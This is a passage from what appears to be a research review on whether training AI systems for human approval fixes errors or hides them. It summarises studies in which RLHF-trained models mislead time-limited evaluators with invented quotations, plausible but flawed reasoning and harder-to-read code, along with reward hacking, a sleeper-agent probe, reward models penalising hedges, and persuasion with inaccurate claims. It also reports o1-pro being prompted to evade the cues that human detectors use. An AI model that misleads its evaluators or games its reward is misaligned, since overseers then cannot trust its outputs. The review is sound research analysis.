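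Dawel and colleagues' participants nearly doubled their accuracy, which is possible only from a low starting point. The viewers in Miller and colleagues' experiment, who saw equal numbers of real and generated faces, were right about 43% of the time. If Dawel and colleagues' participants started near that level, they would have finished above 80%. Reversing every answer would have raised their accuracy only to about 57%, so in that case they must have learned more than to distrust their first impression.

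Participants' confidence also began to match their accuracy, but only after training. Asking them beforehand how sure they were would not have helped to identify the better judgements.

Training people to notice how typical a face looks may remain useful for longer than training them to spot flaws. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (2026) explains that a software update can remove a flaw, whereas generators drift towards the average because they learn patterns shared by millions of pictures. Gray and colleagues cite a study of three kinds of training, two of which taught people about flaws. None raised accuracy significantly above the 51% that untrained people scored.

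Dawel and colleagues tested only StyleGAN faces. In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says they still need to find out whether the skill carries over to other generators. The results from Sulimani and colleagues are a reason for caution, since viewers in that study were not misled in the first place. A commercial service may also let its users ask for an older, asymmetrical or unusual face, which would weaken the cue.

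### Readers who know how chatbots write

Some people can detect AI text extremely well without special training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first tested five freelancers on 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half from GPT-4o. The four who rarely used language models, or did not use them for writing, judged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones to be AI-generated, a d′ of roughly 0.1. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

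The fifth person, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect at telling AI articles from human ones. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did well. Together, the five caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only 3% of the human ones, a d′ above 3. Across 300 articles from several models, their majority vote was wrong once.

The two groups noticed some of the same features but interpreted them differently. The non-experts took any fancy or rare word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which particular words AI overused. The non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but people made more mistakes. The experts learned this through their work, and nobody in the study told them whether their answers were right.

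Experts in a subject can fail to recognise AI writing about it if they don't know how AI writes. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of detection studies, includes tests in which psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI-written advice from experts' advice, and surgeons could not tell which application statements were AI-written. Only eight surgeons took part, so their result is weaker evidence than that from the 45 psychologists and psychotherapists.

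Russell and colleagues' results also reverse those of Ippolito and colleagues, who found that machines detected AI text better than people did. Binoculars, a detector based on perplexity, caught 67% of the AI articles overall, while the experts' majority vote caught 99%. Only Pangram did about as well as the experts. The experts noticed things that are hard to count, such as quotations in which every speaker sounded the same.

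For the final 60 articles, the researchers compiled the experts' cues into a guide and told OpenAI's o1-pro, then a new model, to write articles that avoided them. The experts' majority vote was still right every time, though the experts became less confident. Some cues remained despite the instructions, and the articles gave people titles such as "Dr." more often than human writers did.

One expert caught none of the articles o1-pro wrote with the guide, while the other four caught between 87% and 100% of them. That expert had caught between 87% and 100% of the articles from earlier models, but only 17% of those o1-pro wrote without the guide. They had come to rely on contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

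### If one of these judges did the selecting

If the expert who missed all 30 articles had been the only judge, every one would have passed, but the other four experts would still have caught nearly all of them. Each expert looked for different cues, such as stock names, groups of three examples or the way quoted people spoke, so selection by one would leave many for the others.

Selection by untrained viewers could even make fakes easier for a trained judge to catch. People in Miller and colleagues' experiment preferred familiar, well-proportioned faces. A generator trained on their judgements would probably produce more such faces, which Dawel and colleagues trained people to suspect. Raters who reward overused words may likewise make generated text easier for a trained judge to catch.

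A cue that still reveals generated outputs would probably stop working if people began using it to select them. Miller and colleagues' program mistook 7 of the 100 generated faces for real ones. Someone who kept only the faces the program mistook for real would need to generate about 14 for each one kept, and the program would catch none of those kept. These faces might still differ from real ones in ways the program did not measure, since the 14 qualities it measured did not fully explain why viewers found the generated faces more human.

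*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) gives an example of leftover cues in text. Four detectors missed at least 80% of a set of rewritten AI passages, but a fifth still ranked AI text as more AI-like than human text about 86% of the time. Two detectors based on perplexity rated rewrites by 2026 models as more human than the human originals. Miller and colleagues found the same reversal in people. The fifth detector worked on text that nobody had yet selected to pass it, which is an argument for keeping some checks out of training.

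A cue disappears faster when many outputs already lack it and the model can easily learn to avoid it. A word known as a sign of AI writing, for example, is easy to drop. If nearly every output has the same fault, choosing among them does little to remove it, as Kamali and colleagues found with Midjourney's polished style.

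## The main RLHF experiment on misleading outputs and the dispute over it

Experiments on synthetic media cannot show how often selection repairs errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge outputs that two language models produced before and after RLHF, then compared the verdicts with an answer key. People approved more of the outputs produced after RLHF, but the models were little or no more accurate. The paper appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference.

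In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published at the same conference a year later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that one of the two models had rarely received the text it needed to answer its questions. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment provides much evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so.

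### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an output. The true reward is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The human reward is 1 if a person with limited time judges the output correct. The training reward is an automatic substitute for human judgement, and RLHF maximises only this reward.

RLHF has repaired errors if the true reward rises along with the training reward, and hidden them if the human reward rises but the true reward does not. The human and true rewards may also both fail to rise, because the model has found outputs that only the reward model scores highly. This happened with the over-optimised summaries in the study by Stiennon and colleagues, and it does less harm because people can see that the outputs are bad.

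Misleading people should also be harder than misleading a reward model, since the model being trained never receives the verdicts of the people who will judge it later. Wen and colleagues call it "U-Sophistry" when training leads a model to mislead people, with the U standing for "unintended". They contrast this with earlier studies in which researchers prompted or trained a model to mislead, or gave it rewards designed to be exploited.

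### The reading and programming tasks

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Three to five people with no time limit had decided the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options, the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to pick one and argue for it.

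The reading model was Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, which was first trained on 531 examples to learn the format. Wen and colleagues then ran RLHF twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, taken from an earlier debate experiment. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers.

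The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. The model was Deepseek-Coder-7B, which also has 7 billion parameters. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule to imitate human verdicts. In a pilot study, people checked a program by running it on an average of 2.4 simple tests they had made up. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning those the starting model's programs passed most often.

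The rule imitated people's verdicts well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. True correctness predicted the verdicts less well, at 0.49. Still, this was RLHF only in a loose sense, because the programming model's training used no human verdicts.

### The evaluators

Wen and colleagues used 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the reading answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. During a training phase, the team had dropped 10 of the first 45 readers for low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and 10 of the first 20 programmers for carelessness or for handing in answers that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining judges were probably more careful than many raters in commercial RLHF.

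Readers saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. Most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage. Some of Bard's raters reportedly also had three minutes. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, with readers getting $3 instead of $1.50 and programmers getting up to $9 for a program.

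Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The study took 150 hours of human work.

### How verdicts changed after RLHF

Approval of wrong outputs rose sharply in all three training runs.

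| Training run | Wrong-approval rate | Share of verdicts that were mistaken | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The wrong-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. This rules out the explanation that the trained model's remaining errors were on harder questions. On the reading task, each question had only two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong answer both times, and RLHF could have changed only the argument for it.

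Each run's sample contained about 100 such questions, so each rise has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain any of the three rises, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain, especially in programming, where the rise of 18.3 points could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 32. Most evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs (71% and 76% in the two reading runs and 90% in programming), so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

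A rise in wrong approvals could still mean only that people had become more willing to approve everything. The published figures are enough to check this. Approved outputs are either right or wrong, and a mistaken verdict is either an approved wrong output or a rejected correct one. Adding the approval rate to the rate of mistaken verdicts counts the approved wrong outputs twice and every correct output once. So, as shares of all outputs,

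approved and wrong = (approved + mistaken verdicts − correct) / 2.

With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points and mistaken verdicts by 7.4, while the share of correct answers fell by 1.8. The share of answers that were wrong and approved therefore rose by 9.3 points, and the share that were correct and approved rose by 0.1. Almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers, and people were not noticeably more likely to approve correct ones, so d′ must have fallen.

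The paper's text describes the change in correctness for the other two runs as small but gives no exact figure. If correctness did not change, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved rose by about 11 percentage points with the task-specific reward and 14 in programming. On the same assumption, the share that were correct and approved fell by about 5 points with the task-specific reward and did not change in programming.

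With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of worse-than-chance result with generated faces. In the RLHF experiment, though, part of the effect may come from counting every "unsure" as a rejection, which is scored as a mistake whenever the answer was right.

People tried at least as hard when judging the model's outputs after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Both groups were also more confident when they were wrong. Readers more often reported 100% confidence, and programmers more often reported 75%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew the problems were hard and so hesitated to call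 any program free of bugs.

### The cues that disappeared

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' written reasons to work out which cues had revealed the starting model's errors. On the reading task, one common cue was self-contradiction. In one case, the starting model chose answer B but argued in detail for A before giving a reason for B, and the evaluator objected that the argument supported both. After RLHF, the model's arguments for its wrong choices were consistent.

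Both versions of the model made up quotations from the passage, but after training the quotations were more relevant to the answer. The starting model's were sometimes nonsense, or supported the other option. In another example, a question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, and both versions wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money. The starting model gave a loose chain of reasoning, while the trained model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and gains of billions of dollars. The evaluator cited these statistics as a reason to agree. The figures described benefits to national economies, not to publishers, so they did not support the answer even if they were true, and a reader who checked what they measured could still have caught the error.

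The trained model also made logical mistakes that were harder to notice. The starting model once wrote that a hybrid journal is a mix of two kinds of open access, as though this explained how it differs from a fully open-access journal. The evaluator saw the problem at once. The trained model reached the same wrong answer through a series of plausible steps, one of which did not follow.

In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model had never seen these tests, but its training reward came from simple tests, and evaluators also wrote simple tests. The change is partly a real improvement, since a program that handles simple inputs is better than one that handles none. In one example, the starting model's program passed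 none of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%. The evaluator was certain that the trained model's program was correct after it passed four tests they had written.

The other cue in programming was code that would crash on unusual inputs, for example because it asked for the item before the first one in a list. Evaluators often looked for such mistakes first. The trained model made fewer of them than the starting model, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests instead.

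RLHF also made the programs harder to read. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more branches and loops. In one pair of programs, the starting model put its mistake in a short function called "check", where a reader could find it easily, while the trained model wrote one long block of nested loops. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, but it passed every test the evaluator tried.

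Only this last change was measured. The evidence for the others comes from evaluators' notes and from examples that Wen and colleagues picked to illustrate them, and the paper doesn't report how often each cue appeared before and after training. The examples fit the fall in people's accuracy, but they cannot show which lost cue mattered most.

### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained both models directly on the true reward, which the reading model received only for correct answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the same 250 questions. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The wrong-approval rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

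On the reading task, this reward depended only on whether the chosen answer was correct, not on the argument for it. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program was correct.

This control shows that the training code could improve the models when the reward was right, so a broken algorithm does not explain why correctness stayed flat in the main runs. It also suggests that people made more mistakes because of what was rewarded, not because of reinforcement learning itself. However, few developers can train with a correct reward, because they generally rely on raters because they cannot score every answer correctly themselves.

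### A probe that failed

A probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), might find errors that people cannot see. Researchers at Anthropic had built one to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. They took two short texts, one in which an AI answers yes when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers no, and used the difference between the model's activations on the two as a detector. It scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

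Wen and colleagues replaced the simple difference with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. This probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. They concluded that methods tested on deliberately planted deception may not catch the kind that training produces by accident.

The result is a fair warning about the method, but it does not show that the model had no internal sign of its errors. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, reads it as a failure to transfer from one task to another. A simpler possibility is that the small model could not tell a right answer from a wrong one, so its activations held no difference for a probe to find. A sleeper agent's activations should differ when it writes bad code, because it switches to doing so on a signal.

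### Missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found the problem while trying to extend the experiment. Using the published code, they reproduced the main training result on the reading task with the general reward. The reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues say its makers had not known this.

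They traced this to the RLHF code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, although Llama-2-7B could have handled up to 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. The shortened story was not enough in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, but it answered well over 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story, so it was probably a reasonable judge.

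The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the story. They could not check quotations, so an invented one could score as high as a real one. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the story, so it could learn only what arguments for correct answers tend to sound like.

Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions either restriction. That is not quite right for the reward model, because an appendix table lists its inputs and the passage is not among them. But the main text does not point out the omission, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the model being trained saw only the first tenth of a story.

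The outcome is unsurprising given these restrictions. With two options and no relevant text, the model could do little better than guess, and its accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after. It could raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly for whichever letter it had picked.

The control described above complicates this account a little, because accuracy on the reading task rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have learned something about the right answers, perhaps from the opening of the story or the wording of the options. The critique doesn't discuss this result.

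### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward run with the restrictions removed. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. To handle the longer text, they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before it answered, whereas the original model had answered first and argued afterwards. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's instructions to describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story.

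Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score now rose with it instead of moving in the opposite direction. The new model also stopped favouring one letter. The curve recorded during training shows a larger gain, from 36% to 70%, but part of that came from the model learning the format rather than reading better. At first it ran out of space more often before reaching an answer, which helps explain why its accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

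Several things had changed at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran one more test. They kept the new model and instructions but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference between the original run and the rerun.

When Chandna and colleagues restored the truncation, reward hacking, which they define here as a rising training reward with falling true correctness, did not return. Something else they had changed must have removed it, either the newer model or the new instructions. They did not have the computing budget to find out which, as each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days. They write in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the two kinds of missing text, but their own test contradicts this.

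The quotation checker is one possible explanation. If it stayed in place during this test, the reward model could have penalised invented quotations without access to the story. Inventing quotations was one of the main ways the original model misled people.

The definition also makes the disappearance less reassuring than it sounds. In the original general-reward run, correctness fell by only 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from no change in a sample of 250 questions. The important finding was that human approval rose without a matching rise in correctness. The test with restored truncation showed the same pattern with the reward model in place of people: its score rose while accuracy barely moved. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so it is unknown whether the answers would also have misled people.

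Their other evidence is also limited. They reran only one of the three training runs and did not test the task-specific reward, although it had the same missing text. For the programming task, they measured the accuracy of the published starting model and inspected the code and data, but did not repeat RLHF. The code cut off prompts longer than 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30% of problem descriptions according to the body of the critique and 35% according to its summary. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, so the model may have learned to write dense code to fit, which could explain some of the loss of readability.

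### The reply

Chandna and colleagues posted an earlier version of the critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. That version, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), includes a reply from the original team.

Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the library they used. They accept that the leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, but think many smaller ones cannot. This is a reasonable defence of truncation in general, but a much weaker defence of cutting a 5,000-token story to 482 tokens and then asking about the missing part.

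They say that withholding the story from the reward model was realistic because it imitated a person who has no time to check a long source. Earlier research on supervising AI systems had also used judges who could not see the text, but Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The realism argument also covers only the reward model, since a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer the question. The people in this study did have the story, so they could catch some invented evidence that the reward model could not.

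Wen and colleagues describe their experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a certain fault in order to study it. They meant the reward to be flawed, but they did not prompt the model to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They regard the effect on people as unintended because the reward's flaws differed from those of the human evaluators, though they add that intention is a matter of degree.

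This is a defensible use of "unintended", and the robot hand would also count. But the paper presented the work differently, describing a "standard RLHF pipeline" and "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasting itself with studies that used rewards designed to be exploited. A reader would have taken the result as evidence about what normal training does, but that interpretation no longer holds for the reading task.

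### What survives

Nobody has disputed the human measurements. People who had the passage, a reason to be right and some training approved wrong answers much more often after RLHF, even though the models had not become more accurate. The kind of failure seen with the robot hand can therefore happen with text too, and a model trained on an automatic reward can also mislead people who had no part in its training. The critique changes the conditions under which this result applies.

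| Run | Information available to the model | What the reward could check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | Usually too little | Only how the argument sounded | About 52% to 50% |
| Reading, rerun | Full story | The answer, against the full story | 49% to 72% |
| Reading, rerun with truncation restored | Usually too little | The argument, perhaps with marked quotations | Near 50% throughout |
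| Programming | Full problem in about two-thirds of cases | Two simple tests | Little change |

Accuracy stayed near 50% in the runs where the model usually lacked the text and the reward could not check the answer. It rose by 23 points in the runs where the model had the text and the reward could check the answer. We would expect this from the earlier arithmetic, since training replaces visible errors with whatever the model can most easily produce and get approved. A model that saw only a tenth of the story could learn to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, but it had no reliable way to find the right one.

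The rerun changed both conditions together, so it does not show which one matters more. It would be informative to train a model that has the full story using a reward model that does not, because many raters are in roughly the reward model's position. They judge a system that has processed the whole document when they have had time to read only part of it. A model trained this way could learn to answer correctly, but its reward would favour correct answers only to the extent that they are easier to argue for.

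The programming result is better supported. In most cases the model saw the whole problem, and the reward was based on actual tests of its programs. In the 2025 version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming effect. The trained programs misled people because both the reward and the people tested only simple inputs. But Wen and colleagues had built the reward to copy that habit, so it had the same blind spot as their evaluators. A reward model trained on ordinary human feedback would match that blind spot less exactly. The problems were also hard for a model of this size. The starting model solved about 35% of them when Chandna and colleagues tested it, so it may have been unable to write correct programs for many of them. Current models solve far harder problems, and writing a correct program may often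 be the easiest way for them to pass the tests.

The study also leaves open how much the evaluators' limits matter. Wen and colleagues did not vary evaluators' skill or time, and asked them only whether an output was right or wrong. With an hour for each passage, evaluators might have caught most of the invented quotations, which would mean the errors were hard to detect only under time pressure.

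The rerun also does not settle whether the remaining errors became harder to detect. Its model still got 28% of the questions wrong after training, and nobody has asked people to judge those answers. A reward model with access to the story should penalise arguments that conflict with it, so the remaining wrong answers may be the ones that fit the text best. Suppose people approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it, the rate at which they approved the original model's errors after RLHF. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would then fall from about 24% to 20%, but people would catch only about 30% of the wrong answers, down from about 53%.

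## What happens to errors when models are trained for approval or persuasion

Wen and colleagues measured both how many errors their models made and how many of those errors people caught. Most other research on training for human approval covers only one of the two. Studies of wording examine whether readers lose the cues that reveal errors. Studies of persuasion count errors but rarely measure whether anyone noticed them.

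### Confident wording

A confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in 1,500 outputs. The researchers then checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate.

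| Tone | Marked factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked factually wrong by researchers | Largest share of errors crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers' figure. This gives an upper limit on the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, because they may have marked some correct outputs as wrong. They may have done this more often when the tone was cautious, so the table does not prove that caution helped them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. But when the tone was authoritative, they caught at most about one error in eleven, even though they could look things up.

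The true error rates are less certain. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 outputs in each tone, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is a difference of about two outputs. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers marked, so not every impressive style makes errors harder to notice.

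Training on human ratings would make models sound more confident only if raters rewarded a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality, but people may find answers more assertive because they are good. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The models differed in other ways too, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

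### Hedges

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" is a cue that an answer may be wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families multiple-choice questions and prompted them to say how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Hedges therefore had some validity as a cue, although expressions of certainty were far from reliable.

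The team then showed the openings of an AI's answers to questions about obscure capital cities to 25 people, who chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of both confident openings ("I'm certain it's") and plain ones ("The answer is"), but looked up about 90% of hedged ones. Dropping a hedge therefore has much the same effect on readers as claiming to be certain.

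Confident errors also had a lasting effect. In another test, five of the first 20 answers expressed certainty but named the wrong city. On the next 30 questions, where confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, participants made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had instead seen five correct but hedged answers.

Raters seem to slightly prefer plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined four collections of comparisons that developers had used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and expressions of certainty were also a little more common in the rejected texts.

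This small difference implies that when only one text in a pair contains a hedge, that text loses at least 53% of the time. With β = 0.05, as in the earlier example, a preference that slight could make hedged answers about ten times rarer relative to plain ones. The calculation assumes that the hedge caused the lower rating, but some hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

The reward model penalised hedges heavily. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. As expected, the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models without RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the versions with RLHF did the opposite. The comparison shows a loss of warnings of uncertainty, but not whether the models' answers became more or less accurate.

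Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model and four more recent ones, including the leader of a public ranking. All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than a wrong answer that began "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. A plain correct answer should still score higher than a hedged correct answer or a plain wrong one, so these results don't mean that training would favour wrong answers. But when the model being trained can't answer a question reliably, the reward encourages guessing without a warning.

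Fein and colleagues partly corrected this by calculating the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, then removing that component before scoring. The corrected models scored plain statements higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged statements higher where they could not. The method did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

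### Declining to answer

Raters can easily see when a model declines to answer, and they mark it down. In an earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error and another rated overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, while factual errors lowered it much less. Training on such scores would reward a model for attempting every question, whether or not it could answer correctly.

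Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing. Models with extra training to follow instructions gave more correct answers and avoided fewer questions, but they also gave more wrong answers. In a separate study, people who judged the models' outputs often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Even on easy questions, the models made some errors and people could not be relied on to spot them.

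A model can give more wrong answers after training without each answer becoming less trustworthy. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets 30 right and 20 wrong and declines 50. After training, it gets 60 right and 35 wrong and declines 5. It now gives 15 more wrong answers, but the share of its answers that are right has risen from 60% to 63%. The harm comes mainly from the loss of refusals, because people could tell from a refusal that they needed to look elsewhere.

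It is also unclear how much of the change came from human feedback. The trained BLOOM models were trained on examples of many tasks, not on ratings. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also counted replies that failed to address the question as avoidance. A raw model that merely continues the text of a question isn't expressing caution, so training it to answer doesn't remove a deliberate warning.

The newest models in that study date from 2023. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar faults in OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but anecdotes cannot show how common the faults were. In more recent tests, refusal rates differ widely between models and show no steady decline.

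In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more often, so it gave false descriptions 30.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Two versions of ChatGPT 5.6 almost never declined to answer, while Gemini models declined about 6% of the time, Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. The highest and lowest rates both came from OpenAI models, so training a commercial chatbot does not always remove refusals.

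A model that often declines to answer may still be poor at choosing when to decline. When the researchers replaced the correct option with another wrong one, the eight models declined only 5 percentage points more often on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of them. A refusal was therefore weak evidence that the correct option was missing.

Models that control robots have a similar problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 images paired with instructions, many of which a robot should have declined or questioned. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Letting them reason for longer made them less likely to decline when they should.

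### Training for persuasion

Research on persuasion provides better evidence about errors, because researchers can count false claims that nobody noticed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

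One of the experiments used selection directly. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 replies and the reward model selected one. Although people did not select the replies, the reward model was trained on real changes of opinion, and the team tested the result on real people. The selection was fairly mild, since best-of-12 moves each reply a distance of at most 1.6 from the starting model.

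The table compares this with other changes that affected persuasion or accuracy. Persuasion is in points on a 100-point agreement scale, and accuracy is in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with replies chosen by the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
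| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 405B told to use made-up information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The first row is the best evidence that selecting for human approval can increase errors, although the effect is small. Selection was less effective with commercial models, where it raised persuasion by an average of only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies varied less. Accuracy fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but outsiders don't know how OpenAI changed the training, so they cannot attribute the fall to selection for approval.

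Training a model on conversations that persuaded people does not always increase errors, as the second row shows. The team trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which made the models more accurate but no more persuasive. Some of those conversations may have come from stronger models, in which case the Llama models would have been copying more accurate writing.

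False claims do not seem to have caused the gains in persuasion. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to present many facts and evidence. This strategy raised the number of checkable claims that the newer GPT-4o made from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25, while the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. But telling Llama 405B to invent information made it no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no evidence that more false claims meant more persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

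People therefore seem to have responded to the amount of information, whether or not it was true. A model that has to supply many more claims may run out of facts it can state reliably and start making mistakes. This resembles the equal-reward result, because judges who reward true and false claims alike don't train the model to remove the false ones.

The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about 0.9 to 6.6 per conversation, while accurate ones would rise from about 4.7 to 15.5. The participants did not say which claims they thought were false, so it is unclear how many errors they noticed.

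### Simulated audiences

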